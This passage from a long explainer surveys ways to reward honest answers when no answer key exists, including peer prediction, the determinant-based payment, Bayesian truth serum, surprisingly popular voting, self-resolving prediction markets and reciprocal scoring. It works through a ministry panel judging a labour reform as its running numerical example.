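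*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. For example, students might grade one another's essays as good, okay or fail. If one student's "good" coincides with another's "okay" on the same essay more often than chance would produce, the organiser counts that pair as an agreement. The organiser then subtracts agreement across different essays as before.

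To do this, the organiser must know which pairs of answers occur together more often than by chance. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that the organiser can make sincerity strictly the best strategy exactly when no two answers have the same pattern of agreements. For example, if "good" and "okay" each count as agreeing with both "good" and "okay" but disagreeing with "fail", a student who means "good" loses nothing by writing "okay".

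Shnayder and colleagues also describe a version in which the organiser estimates the pattern from the reports. This version requires reports on many questions, and its guarantee holds only approximately.

### Paying for shared information

These rewards have a common structure, according to Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. Each pays a respondent for how much her report reveals about someone else's. The standard measure of this is Claude Shannon's mutual information. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two people answered independently:

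I = Σ P(x, y) × ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. If the two people's answers are unrelated, every ratio equals 1 and the mutual information is 0. For two sincere panellists it is 0.0135.

Peer prediction with the logarithmic score already rewards this quantity. If the ministry ignored a panellist's report and always forecast a 0.26 probability that her colleague would say "yes", the average score would be −0.573. When the ministry bases its forecast on her sincere report, the average is −0.560, and the improvement is exactly the mutual information.

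Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying each respondent the mutual information between her reports and a colleague's. Their proof relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A strategy turns a respondent's signal into a report without using the colleague's signal, so it can lose information about that signal but cannot add any. If a panellist reports half of her "yes" signals as "no", her pay, which is the mutual information between her reports and a sincere colleague's, drops from 0.0135 to 0.0056.

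This guarantee is stronger than the one for peer prediction. A panellist does best to be sincere whatever her colleague does, so she doesn't need to trust that others are honest. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. If her colleague answers at random, she earns nothing, but lying would not have earned her anything either.

The ministry can't calculate the formula directly because it observes answers, not the probabilities in the formula. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by assuming infinitely many questions. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains why no fixed number of questions is enough for Shannon's measure. When the ministry calculates a payment from a fixed number of answer pairs, the expected payment is always a polynomial in the probabilities of those pairs. Shannon's formula contains logarithms, so no such payment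 can equal Shannon's measure on average for every panel.

### The determinant method

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that avoids the logarithms. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the determinant of the two-by-two table of answer probabilities:

D = P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes)

For two sincere panellists this is 0.1 × 0.58 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324. It is zero if their answers are unrelated.

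Suppose a panellist reports "yes" with probability a when her signal is "yes" and with probability b when it is "no". The determinant then becomes

(a − b) × D

A sincere panellist has a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves D unchanged. If she always gives the same answer, a equals b and the determinant is zero. If she answers "no" on half of her "yes" signals, she halves the determinant. Her colleague's strategy multiplies D by a similar factor, which she can't influence. No strategy can therefore give the determinant a larger absolute value than sincerity does. The only other strategy that does equally well is reversing every answer, which changes only the sign of D.

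Kong's method bases the payment on D², so the sign of D does not matter. The ministry does not know the probabilities, so it estimates D² by dividing the questions into two groups. For each group, it counts how often the two panellists gave each pair of answers, puts the counts into a table and calculates the determinant. It then multiplies the two determinants. The groups contain different questions, so their random errors are independent, and the product is on average proportional to D². Squaring the determinant from a single group would also reward the random errors.

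Each group needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, so the minimum total is four questions for yes-or-no answers and six for the three essay grades. The ministry and the panellists do not need a common prior. One panellist can believe that half of all reforms work and another that hardly any do, as long as both regard the reforms as alike before they see the evidence.

With only four questions, however, the payment is mostly luck. Each group of two questions scores +1 if both panellists say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, −1 if each panellist says "yes" only to the question the other answers "no", and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two groups' scores. Two sincere panellists receive +1 about 1.6% of the time, −1 about 1.2% of the time and nothing in the remaining 97%. Their average payment is 0.0042, so Kong's theorem holds for four questions, but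 a panellist would have trouble learning from experience that sincere answers earn more.

A larger batch makes the payment more reliable. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies, among other things, how quickly the variance falls as the number of questions grows. Kong's follow-up, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), looks for further measures that can be written as polynomials. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures* notes that this work aimed partly to give people a better incentive to make an effort, which the determinant does not necessarily do.

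Waggoner and Chen's theorem that no payment rule works for every possible panel still holds, because Kong restricts the panels. Kong assumes that the questions are alike and independent of one another, that respondents do not communicate, and that each respondent uses the same strategy for every question. The last assumption is reasonable if everyone receives the questions in a random order. But if the panellists could see that some reforms came during a boom and others during a recession, they could use that to coordinate their answers and ignore their evidence.

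### From sincere reports to the truth

The proofs that these methods reward sincerity do not require a true answer to exist, so they also cover matters of taste, such as Kong's example of whether people like a restaurant chain. The ministry wants more than sincerity about the labour reform. Advocates of these methods also claim that informed people tend to make different mistakes. One economist's survey may have missed small firms, while another's tax records may have been out of date. If their mistakes are unrelated, their reports can agree more often than chance only because both economists are observing the same reform. What the reports have in common therefore provides information about the reform, even if nobody ever learns the true answer.

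Kong makes this precise for the students who grade essays. He or she might be a harsh grader or a careless one, but the theorem assumes that once the true grade of an essay is given, one student's errors say nothing about another's. The same assumption holds in the labour reform example, where it splits the determinant into three factors:

D = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0324

Each of the first two factors measures how much more often one panellist's signal is "yes" when the reform worked than when it did not. If one panellist's signals were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, her factor would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Her expected payment is proportional to the square of D, so it would rise by 78% if she were scored against the same colleague. The ministry therefore pays more for better evidence, even though it never learns which reforms worked.

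With only two panellists, both would receive the same payment, because the determinant treats them symmetrically. Adding a third allows their payments to differ. Kong proves that if at least three respondents have some real information, the difference between any two people's expected payments is proportional to the difference between the scores they would get against the answer key. With enough questions, the ministry could rank its economists by accuracy without the key.

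This partly answers the objection that an organiser who is wrong about how signals are related will never see an outcome that reveals the mistake. With many similar questions, the organiser does not have to specify that relationship. The organiser still cannot detect an error that everybody shares from the reports alone, but can make such errors less likely by pairing respondents who rely on different sources, such as economists who have studied different regions.

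The methods also work better for questions that can be grouped into large batches of similar ones. Content moderators judge thousands of posts and students may grade dozens of essays, so an organiser can assemble such a batch. A ministry that wants to know about one reform would have to find other reforms that its panellists regard as interchangeable with it. Otherwise, it can use peer prediction on the single question only if it can find out how likely one economist is to say "yes" when another does.

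## The case for asking people to predict each other's answers

A ministry assessing only one reform can get the probabilities it lacks from the panellists. Dražen Prelec of MIT showed how in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers the question and forecasts what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser rewards respondents for accurate forecasts and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Respondents must still have a common prior, but the organiser no longer has to know it.

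### How the Bayesian truth serum scores an answer

As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) write it in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, the score of a respondent who gives answer k is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, and yⱼ is her own forecast for answer j. The sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses.

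The first term is the information score. Suppose 30% of respondents say "yes", and the geometric mean of their forecasts of that share is 20%. Everyone who says "yes" then receives ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, even though most people say "no". The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

Someone with an unusual opinion expects it to be more common than others predict, because her own opinion is evidence about what other people think. On the economists' panel, someone with a "yes" signal expects 38% of her colleagues to have one too, while someone with a "no" signal expects only 22% to have a "yes" signal. The panel's average forecast of "yes" answers lies between these figures, so a panellist with a "yes" signal thinks it is too low. A panellist with a "no" signal thinks it is too high, and so expects more "no" answers than the panel predicts.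 Each therefore expects her own answer to be surprisingly common, whichever answer the majority gives.

If the panel is very large and everyone is sincere, the information scores depend only on whether the reform worked:

| | Reform caused the fall | Reform did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who answer "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the forecasts for "yes" | 34% | 24% |
| Information score for answering "yes" | 0.85 | −0.19 |
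| Information score for answering "no" | −1.17 | 0.07 |

A panellist with a "yes" signal believes that the reform worked with probability 0.31. If she answers "yes", her expected information score is

0.31 × 0.85 + 0.69 × (−0.19) ≈ 0.13

and if she answers "no", it is

0.31 × (−1.17) + 0.69 × 0.07 ≈ −0.31

She should say "yes", even though she thinks the reform probably failed and expects most of her colleagues to say "no". If her signal is "no", she expects 0.04 for a sincere answer and −0.17 for a false one.

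Her answer doesn't affect her prediction score, which works like a logarithmic score with the panel's answers as the outcome. So she does best by forecasting the percentage she expects, whether 38% or 22%.

Mytsyk and colleagues note that when α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero, so the ministry can promise a fixed fee and use the scores only to redistribute it. With a smaller α, a sincere panel scores higher on average than one that ignores its evidence. If every panellist says "no" and predicts that everyone else will too, they all score 0, whereas a sincere panel averages about 0.03 when α is 0.5.

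### Why sincere answers form an equilibrium

The proof uses the logarithmic score in a less obvious way. Let ω stand for the way the whole panel's signals divide, which in this example is either 80% or 20% "yes". A colleague with signal j forecasts that answer k will have a share of p(k | j), and its actual share is p(k | ω). The information score for answer k is the average, over all colleagues, of the logarithm of p(k | ω)/p(k | j). If signals are independent once ω is given, Bayes' rule turns this ratio into another one:

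p(k | ω) / p(k | j) = p(ω | j, k) / p(ω | j)

The numerator on the right is the probability of the actual split for someone who knows both the colleague's signal and a second signal, k. The denominator is the probability for someone who knows only the colleague's signal. For example, a colleague with a "yes" signal gives the 80% split a probability of 0.31, and a second "yes" would raise that probability to 0.64. If 80% is the actual split, the ratio is about 2.08, the same as 0.8/0.385.

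A panellist therefore receives a logarithmic score for a forecast of ω that combines her colleague's evidence with her answer. The denominator doesn't depend on her answer. Since the logarithmic score is strictly proper, she expects the highest score when the forecast uses her real signal. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* reaches Prelec's results in a related way, using the data processing inequality.

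The argument holds only if colleagues answer sincerely and forecast correctly. The panel must also be large enough that the share of people giving each answer matches its probability and no one person can noticeably change the averages. As with peer prediction, different signals must lead to different beliefs about other people.

The common prior is the hardest assumption to defend for a contested question. Suppose a panellist thinks that 10% of such reforms work, but her colleagues all start from 50%. They will forecast a "yes" share of 68% or 32%, depending on their signals, and she thinks these forecasts are far too high. With a "yes" signal, she expects to score −0.33 for answering "yes" and 0.03 for answering "no", so she does better by lying. Lehmann points out that organisers could use the forecasts to check whether respondents share a prior, but found no study that reported doing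 so.

### Smaller panels and more than two answers

Lehmann gives 16 responses as the minimum for the Bayesian truth serum. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, explain that the number needed depends on the respondents' prior, which the organiser does not know. In their three-respondent example, someone with a "high" signal expects to score −0.45 if she answers truthfully and 0.30 if she lies.

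The question about the labour reform causes the opposite problem. Prelec's formula for small groups adds one imaginary vote for each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On a panel of three, the imaginary "yes" makes that answer look far more common than anyone predicted, so even a panellist with a "no" signal does better to say "yes". The panel needs at least 12 members for her to do better by answering sincerely.

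For yes-or-no questions, Witkowski and Parkes repair the serum so that it works with any group of at least three. The organiser takes one colleague's forecast and moves it up if the panellist says "yes" and down if she says "no". The move is the same size in both directions, and is the largest that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. The organiser then scores the adjusted forecast against a third panellist's answer, using a quadratic score equivalent to the Brier penalty. The panellist also receives a separate score for her own forecast.

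Under a quadratic score, she expects to do best when the adjusted forecast is as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew both her own signal and her colleague's:

| Her signal | Her colleague's forecast of "yes" | Her belief if she knew both signals | Adjusted forecast if she says "yes" | Adjusted forecast if she says "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 0.385 | 0.584 | 0.769 | 0 |
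| "Yes" | 0.216 | 0.260 | 0.432 | 0 |
| "No" | 0.385 | 0.260 | 0.769 | 0 |
| "No" | 0.216 | 0.204 | 0.432 | 0 |

In all four cases, the sincere answer brings the forecast closer to her belief. A "yes" signal always raises her belief above her colleague's forecast, and a "no" signal always lowers it below. The two adjusted forecasts are equally far from the colleague's, so the one on the same side as her belief must be nearer to it. She can see that she should be sincere without knowing her colleague's signal. Scores also never fall below zero, whereas the original serum has no limit on the penalty for wrongly forecasting 0% or 100%.

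Witkowski and Parkes also extended the method to respondents with different priors, but the organiser must then question them before and after they see their evidence. This is practical for product reviews but not for opinion polls, because poll respondents already hold their opinions.

For questions with more than two possible answers, Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings proposed a different repair in 2013. A panellist earns something for her answer only if it matches a colleague's. The amount is 1 divided by the probability that the colleague's forecast gave to that answer, so she earns more for matching on an answer the colleague thought rare. If her signal is "yes", she expects 0.385/0.385, or 1, for saying "yes" and 0.615/0.784, or 0.78, for saying "no". The method works for any number of answers, as long as the people who hold each opinion expect it to be more common than other people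 do.

### Bayesian markets and choice matching

Some people find it hard to forecast percentages. Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian markets (2017) replace the forecast with a decision to buy or sell. The organiser asks a yes-or-no question and creates an asset whose payout equals the share of "yes" answers. Respondents who answer "yes" may only buy the asset, and those who answer "no" may only sell it, at a price the organiser draws at random.

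Suppose the price for the labour reform question is 0.30. A panellist with a "yes" signal expects the asset to pay 0.38, so she wants to buy and must answer "yes" to do so. A panellist with a "no" signal expects it to pay 0.22 and wants to sell. If the price were 0.10, both would want to buy, and the one with the "no" signal would have a reason to lie. The organiser therefore cancels all trades unless most people who answered "yes" want to buy and most who answered "no" want to sell.

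In choice matching, which Prelec's laboratory at MIT lists under the title *Honesty by type-matching* (2019), respondents answer the main question and a second question that the organiser can score. The second could again be a forecast of how others will answer. Part of each respondent's payment then depends on her own forecast, and the rest on the average score of the other people who gave the same main answer. She thinks her own forecast is the best available, so she wants to be grouped with people who make the same one. A panellist with a "yes" signal who answers "no" joins a group that forecasts 22% instead of 38%. She expects this to raise the Brier penalty for the group part of her payment by (0.385 − 0.216)², or about 0.028.

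Both methods are easier to explain than a logarithm of a geometric mean, but they rely on the same connection between a person's opinion and her beliefs about other people's opinions.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

An organiser can use the serum to decide whom to pay, but not which answer to believe. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to choose an answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, and it involves no payment. They intend it for what Prelec calls impersonal questions, such as what the capital of a state is, rather than personal ones, such as how somebody would vote in a referendum.

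One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large historic city. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg also tend to realise that many others don't. Giving more weight to confident voters does not correct the majority's error, since both groups are about equally confident.

Prelec and colleagues compare this question with an idealised version of "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?" to show that no method based only on votes and confidence can always succeed.

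| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Share of "yes" votes that "yes" voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of "yes" votes that "no" voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | "No" | "Yes" |
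| Correct answer | "No" | "Yes" |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so only the predictions distinguish them. Before considering their private evidence, respondents give "yes" a prior probability of 7/12 for Philadelphia and 1/3 for Columbia.

The proof for two answers assumes that respondents know what share of people would vote for an answer if it were correct and what share would if it were wrong, but not which is the case. Their predictions are therefore weighted averages of the two shares. Prelec and colleagues prove that an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong, provided that people vote for it whenever their belief in it exceeds a fixed threshold. The average prediction for the correct answer is therefore below its actual share, unless everyone votes for it.

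The rule also works for the labour reform if the panellists report their signals. When the reform worked, 80% say "yes" and the average prediction is 35%. When it did not, 20% say "yes" and the average prediction is 25%. But if the ministry asks which answer is more likely, every panellist says "no" in both cases, because even those with a "yes" signal think there is only a 31% chance that the reform worked. The ministry would have to set a lower threshold, for example by asking panellists to say "yes" if they think the probability is above 10%.

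When a question has more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. The organiser must then compare what each group of voters predicts about the others. This method is certain to find the correct answer only if the people who vote for it consider it more probable than everyone else does.

### Tests of the rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements whose correct answers they knew. Across all of them, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. For the 290 on which they had also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

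The advantage varied by subject. Three groups of students and other volunteers judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and the rule made 48% fewer errors than majority voting. These questions suit the rule because people can easily guess why others would get them wrong. On 80 trivia questions, the rule made only 14% fewer errors. For 81% of those questions, respondents predicted a split between 40% and 60%, so the rule's answer rarely differed from the majority's.

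They also asked art professionals whether 20th-century works were worth more than $30,000. The professionals all knew that such prices are rare, and a majority vote in effect counted this shared knowledge once for each voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was correct only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this bias by accepting the higher price once about 25% of the panel had voted for it.

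The rule helps most when many people rely on the same misleading information and a better-informed minority knows that it is a minority. The forecasts do not have to be perfect, because respondents who find them too hard and guess 50% only move the result closer to a majority vote. If the respondents' combined evidence is misleading, the rule can select the wrong answer, so Prelec and colleagues suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence".

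In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) applied the rule to 256 American football games that had not yet been played. The rule appeared to work better among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, but Lee and colleagues later found that a coding error had affected the results for this group.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further studies, and published their plans for the analysis in advance. They tested people's knowledge instead of relying only on self-assessment, and compared the results with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight:

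| Events and respondents | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct | FiveThirtyEight correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games, top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Same races, high scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
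| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule beat the majority in all three groups that had done well on knowledge tests, but by small margins. The largest margin was 3.5 out of 110 election races, with ties counted as half. Among the self-described experts, the rule did clearly worse. Predicting a game also differs from naming a state capital because no minority can already know the answer, although informed fans are more likely to guess it.

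Studies of this size can easily miss a real advantage. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the rule was almost always right with large groups. Yet with 30 respondents and 50 questions, the rule's advantage over the majority was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies.

Others have extended the rule to rankings. Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, so no respondent could predict how often people will choose each ranking. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version that requires much less information from respondents, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) uses rankings and predictions for only some of the items. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*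 (2024), the ranking version clearly improved on classical voting rules in practice.

The rule has been less successful at combining answers from language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the predictions from statistical relationships between the models' answers. It reports that the rule did worse than a majority vote and proposes an inverted version instead.

The rule pays nobody, so it also depends on respondents not trying to influence the result, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes. An economist who wanted the ministry to conclude that its reform had worked could predict very few "yes" votes, which would make "yes" look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues recommend the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this, since a dishonest forecast would lower her prediction score. That works only if she cares more about her payment than the ministry's conclusion.

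## The case for using better-informed forecasters as the answer key

Instead of using the Bayesian truth serum, the ministry could ask each panellist only for the probability that the reform worked, and pay her more the closer she comes to another forecaster's figure. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her best strategy is then to answer honestly, provided the other forecaster has seen much more evidence than she has. Self-resolving prediction markets and reciprocal scoring both use better-informed forecasters in this way, and both work with a single question that may never resolve.

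### Why the other forecaster needs more evidence

Suppose the ministry scores a panellist against the probability that one colleague reports. She does best to report the average figure she expects from that colleague. A sincere colleague with a single signal will say 0.308 if it is "yes" and 0.027 if it is "no". If the panellist has a "yes" signal, she expects a matching "yes" with probability 0.385, so her best report is

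0.385 × 0.308 + 0.615 × 0.027 ≈ 0.135

even though she believes 0.31. The colleague has not seen her signal or her report, so the figure she expects lies much closer to the 10% prior than her own belief does.

The gap shrinks if the colleague has more signals. With five independent signals, for example, the colleague will say 0.31 after three "yes" signals, 0.88 after four and 0.99 after five. Averaging over all the possible combinations gives the panellist's best report:

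| Signals the colleague has | Her best report after a "yes" signal | Her best report after a "no" signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.306 | 0.028 |
| Her real belief | 0.308 | 0.027 |

A colleague with 20 signals is a good substitute for the answer key, because that colleague almost always knows whether the reform worked. The panellist expects the colleague to forecast about 0.99 if it did and almost 0 if it did not, so the average forecast she expects is close to her own probability that it worked.

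Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap is never larger than a fixed number times cᵏ, where k is the number of independent signals. The factor c measures how similar the signals look when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no" (statisticians call it the Bhattacharyya coefficient). For signals that are right with probability 0.8,

c = 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8

so each extra signal lowers the limit by a fifth. Weak evidence is far less useful. If signals were right with probability 0.55, c would be 0.995, and it would take about 890 of them to lower the limit as much as 20 good ones do.

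### The self-resolving prediction market

The ministry is unlikely to find an economist who has seen 20 independent surveys. But in a prediction market where people report in turn, anyone who arrives late has seen all the earlier forecasts and can work out the evidence behind them. Srinivasan and colleagues use the last person's forecast as the answer key.

Each forecaster sees the current forecast and replaces it with her own. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organiser then pays each forecaster, except the last k, according to how far she moved the forecast towards the final one:

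r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the forecast before the panellist changes it, q is her new forecast, and r is the final forecast. The formula is the logarithmic score for her forecast minus the score for the previous one, with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If she moves the forecast from 0.10 to 0.31 and the market closes at 0.80, she earns 0.85. If it closes at 0.05, she loses 0.19.

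The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence arrived after their reports. If the ministry wants 60 forecasters on average and sets k at 20, it closes the market with probability 1/60 after each report. A forecaster then has a 29% chance of being among the last 20. Since she can't tell whether she will be one of them, she still has a reason to examine her evidence.

The final forecaster sees the earlier forecaster's report, so the earlier forecaster no longer needs to shade it towards the prior. If she reports honestly and the others believe her, she expects the final forecast to equal her own belief on average. Later evidence may move the forecast up or down, but if she expected it to rise on average, she should already have reported a higher figure.

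However, she might now try to mislead the people who come after her. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.10 and a panellist has a "no" signal. Her sincere report is 0.027. If she reports 0.308 instead, the others will think that she has a "yes" signal and raise their own forecasts. Her expected payment depends on how many further signals enter the market:

| Signals that arrive after her report | Expected payment for the sincere report | Expected payment for the false report |
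| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.040 | −0.146 |
| 20 | 0.040 | −0.223 |

If nobody adds any evidence, the final forecaster repeats her lie, and she earns four times as much as she would for telling the truth. In this case, one more signal makes lying slightly worse than telling the truth, and with five she expects to lose money by lying.

A forecaster needs more people to follow her if the forecast is very close to 0 or 1, because a few signals cannot move it far from that extreme. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice, since there is little left to learn when a forecast is so confident. That argument is weaker if the earlier forecasters were confident but wrong.

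The organiser could also run two separate markets and score the forecasters in each against the final forecast in the other. No forecaster could then mislead the one she is scored against, but forecasters would again be tempted to shade their reports towards the prior, and each market would contain only half the evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market. They also show that people could trade contracts in it instead of reporting probabilities. If the final forecast were 80%, a contract on "yes" would pay 80 cents, whereas an ordinary prediction market would pay a dollar or nothing.

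### What the proof assumes

The proof needs a common prior so that later forecasters can infer a person's signal from her report. If she moves the forecast from 0.10 to 0.31, they conclude that she has a "yes" signal. Without a common prior, the same move could come from someone who has seen no evidence and thinks that 31% of such reforms work. Different signals must also lead to different beliefs, so that later forecasters can tell the signals apart.

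Signals must also be independent of one another, given the true answer, so that each later signal counts in full. If 20 panellists all relied on one survey, their reports would together contain only one signal, and the final forecaster would know no more than the colleague in the first row of each table.

Finally, the market needs enough participants, each with at least a minimum amount of information. If later forecasters knew less and less, their combined evidence might never outweigh a false report. The market also requires that no single signal be close to decisive. To choose k, the organiser needs to know roughly how weak the weakest signals are, but not the prior.

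Apart from these limits on how informative signals can be, Srinivasan and colleagues make the same assumptions that theorists use to prove that ordinary prediction markets elicit honest forecasts. Critics of the common prior would therefore have to object to those proofs too. But a self-resolving market lacks the outcome that can eventually expose a bad assumption in an ordinary market. Srinivasan and colleagues did not run the market with real people, and they call experiments the most important next step.

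The market also has an uninformative equilibrium, but it pays nothing to anyone after the first forecaster.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues have tested a simpler method. The organiser recruits people who have forecast well and divides them into two groups that do not communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and earns more the closer she gets.

Since nobody has to wait for an outcome, the organiser can ask about causes directly. For example, forecasters can estimate how many people will die if the government imposes a mask mandate immediately and everything else stays the same, and how many will die without the mandate. They don't have to consider how bad the epidemic would have to be before the government acted, so the difference between the two estimates measures what they think the mandate would do.

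If all the groups expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. Karger and colleagues make the same argument with an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie win only if they submit the same forecast of pandemic deaths. Suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that at least one person in the tournament does. If the prize is large enough and Bob and Charlie expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing the modelling too. All three submitting zero is then no longer an equilibrium.

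In a second model, forecasters care a little about the truth and also receive a prize for being close to the average forecast. More effort gives them a more precise signal, and a larger prize leads to more effort. Each does best to report her signal unchanged. But the model assumes that every possible answer is equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. There is no 10% prior to shade reports towards, so the problem that led the panellist to report 0.135 does not arise.

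### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Seventeen superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions. The researchers randomly assigned the online recruits to three groups. One group could win $100 for forecasts close to the outcomes, another for forecasts close to those of the superforecasters, and a control group by lottery.

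The table shows the median error in each group. Karger and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations above or below the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average error.

| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts | Median time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
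| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, which uses only the central forecast, the two rewarded groups did not differ significantly, and both clearly beat the control group. On the second measure, which also covers how widely people spread their forecasts, the group scored against outcomes did better by a small but statistically significant margin.

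This is good evidence that a panel can replace outcomes for questions of this kind. However, the researchers told participants scored against the panel that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so some of the benefit may have come from this advice rather than the reward. Everyone also received a link to historical data for each question, so participants and superforecasters had much of the same evidence. People forecasting the effects of a disputed policy might not have as much evidence in common.

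The second study did ask about policies. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. They worked on the questions for two weeks, and for the first four days they could not see their teammates' forecasts.

Although the teams had no contact, they ranked the policies similarly. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year.

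Nobody can check that figure, but the teams also forecast total deaths without any of these new policies. They expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021, their median forecast was about 110,000, and they gave a 5% chance to a total above 300,000. The country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams agreed closely about which policies were best but badly underestimated the epidemic, so their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy.

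Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions also placed restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the forecasters considered the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. This may be because the forecasters were judging a stricter order than most that American authorities issued.

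### Predicting opinion instead of the event

One objection is that forecasters will predict what others think instead of what will happen. Karger and colleagues cite John Maynard Keynes's example of a beauty contest in which people win by picking the faces other entrants will pick.

In the labour reform example, a panellist who expects her colleague to report sincerely will report 0.135 after a "yes" signal and 0.088 after a "no" signal. But if the colleague is also trying to match her, she should expect the colleague to report 0.135 or 0.088, and her best report after a "yes" signal drops to 0.106. Each further round of this reasoning brings the reports closer to 10%, the figure the ministry had before it asked anyone.

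Karger and colleagues reply that the right forecasters have little reason to behave this way. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions, so someone who expects them to be biased will usually lose money. Large groups also make it less likely that a piece of evidence stays private. Suppose a forecaster has found an untranslated article that matters, and each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is

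0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

so she should assume that the other team knows about it. If both teams find the same evidence and expect each other to have found it, they can converge on what it implies instead of on the prior.

The reply works for evidence that any diligent team would find, such as a published epidemiological model. It is less convincing for a forecaster who interprets that model better than everyone else. If she thinks the other team will miss what she sees, the reward encourages her to keep the insight to herself.

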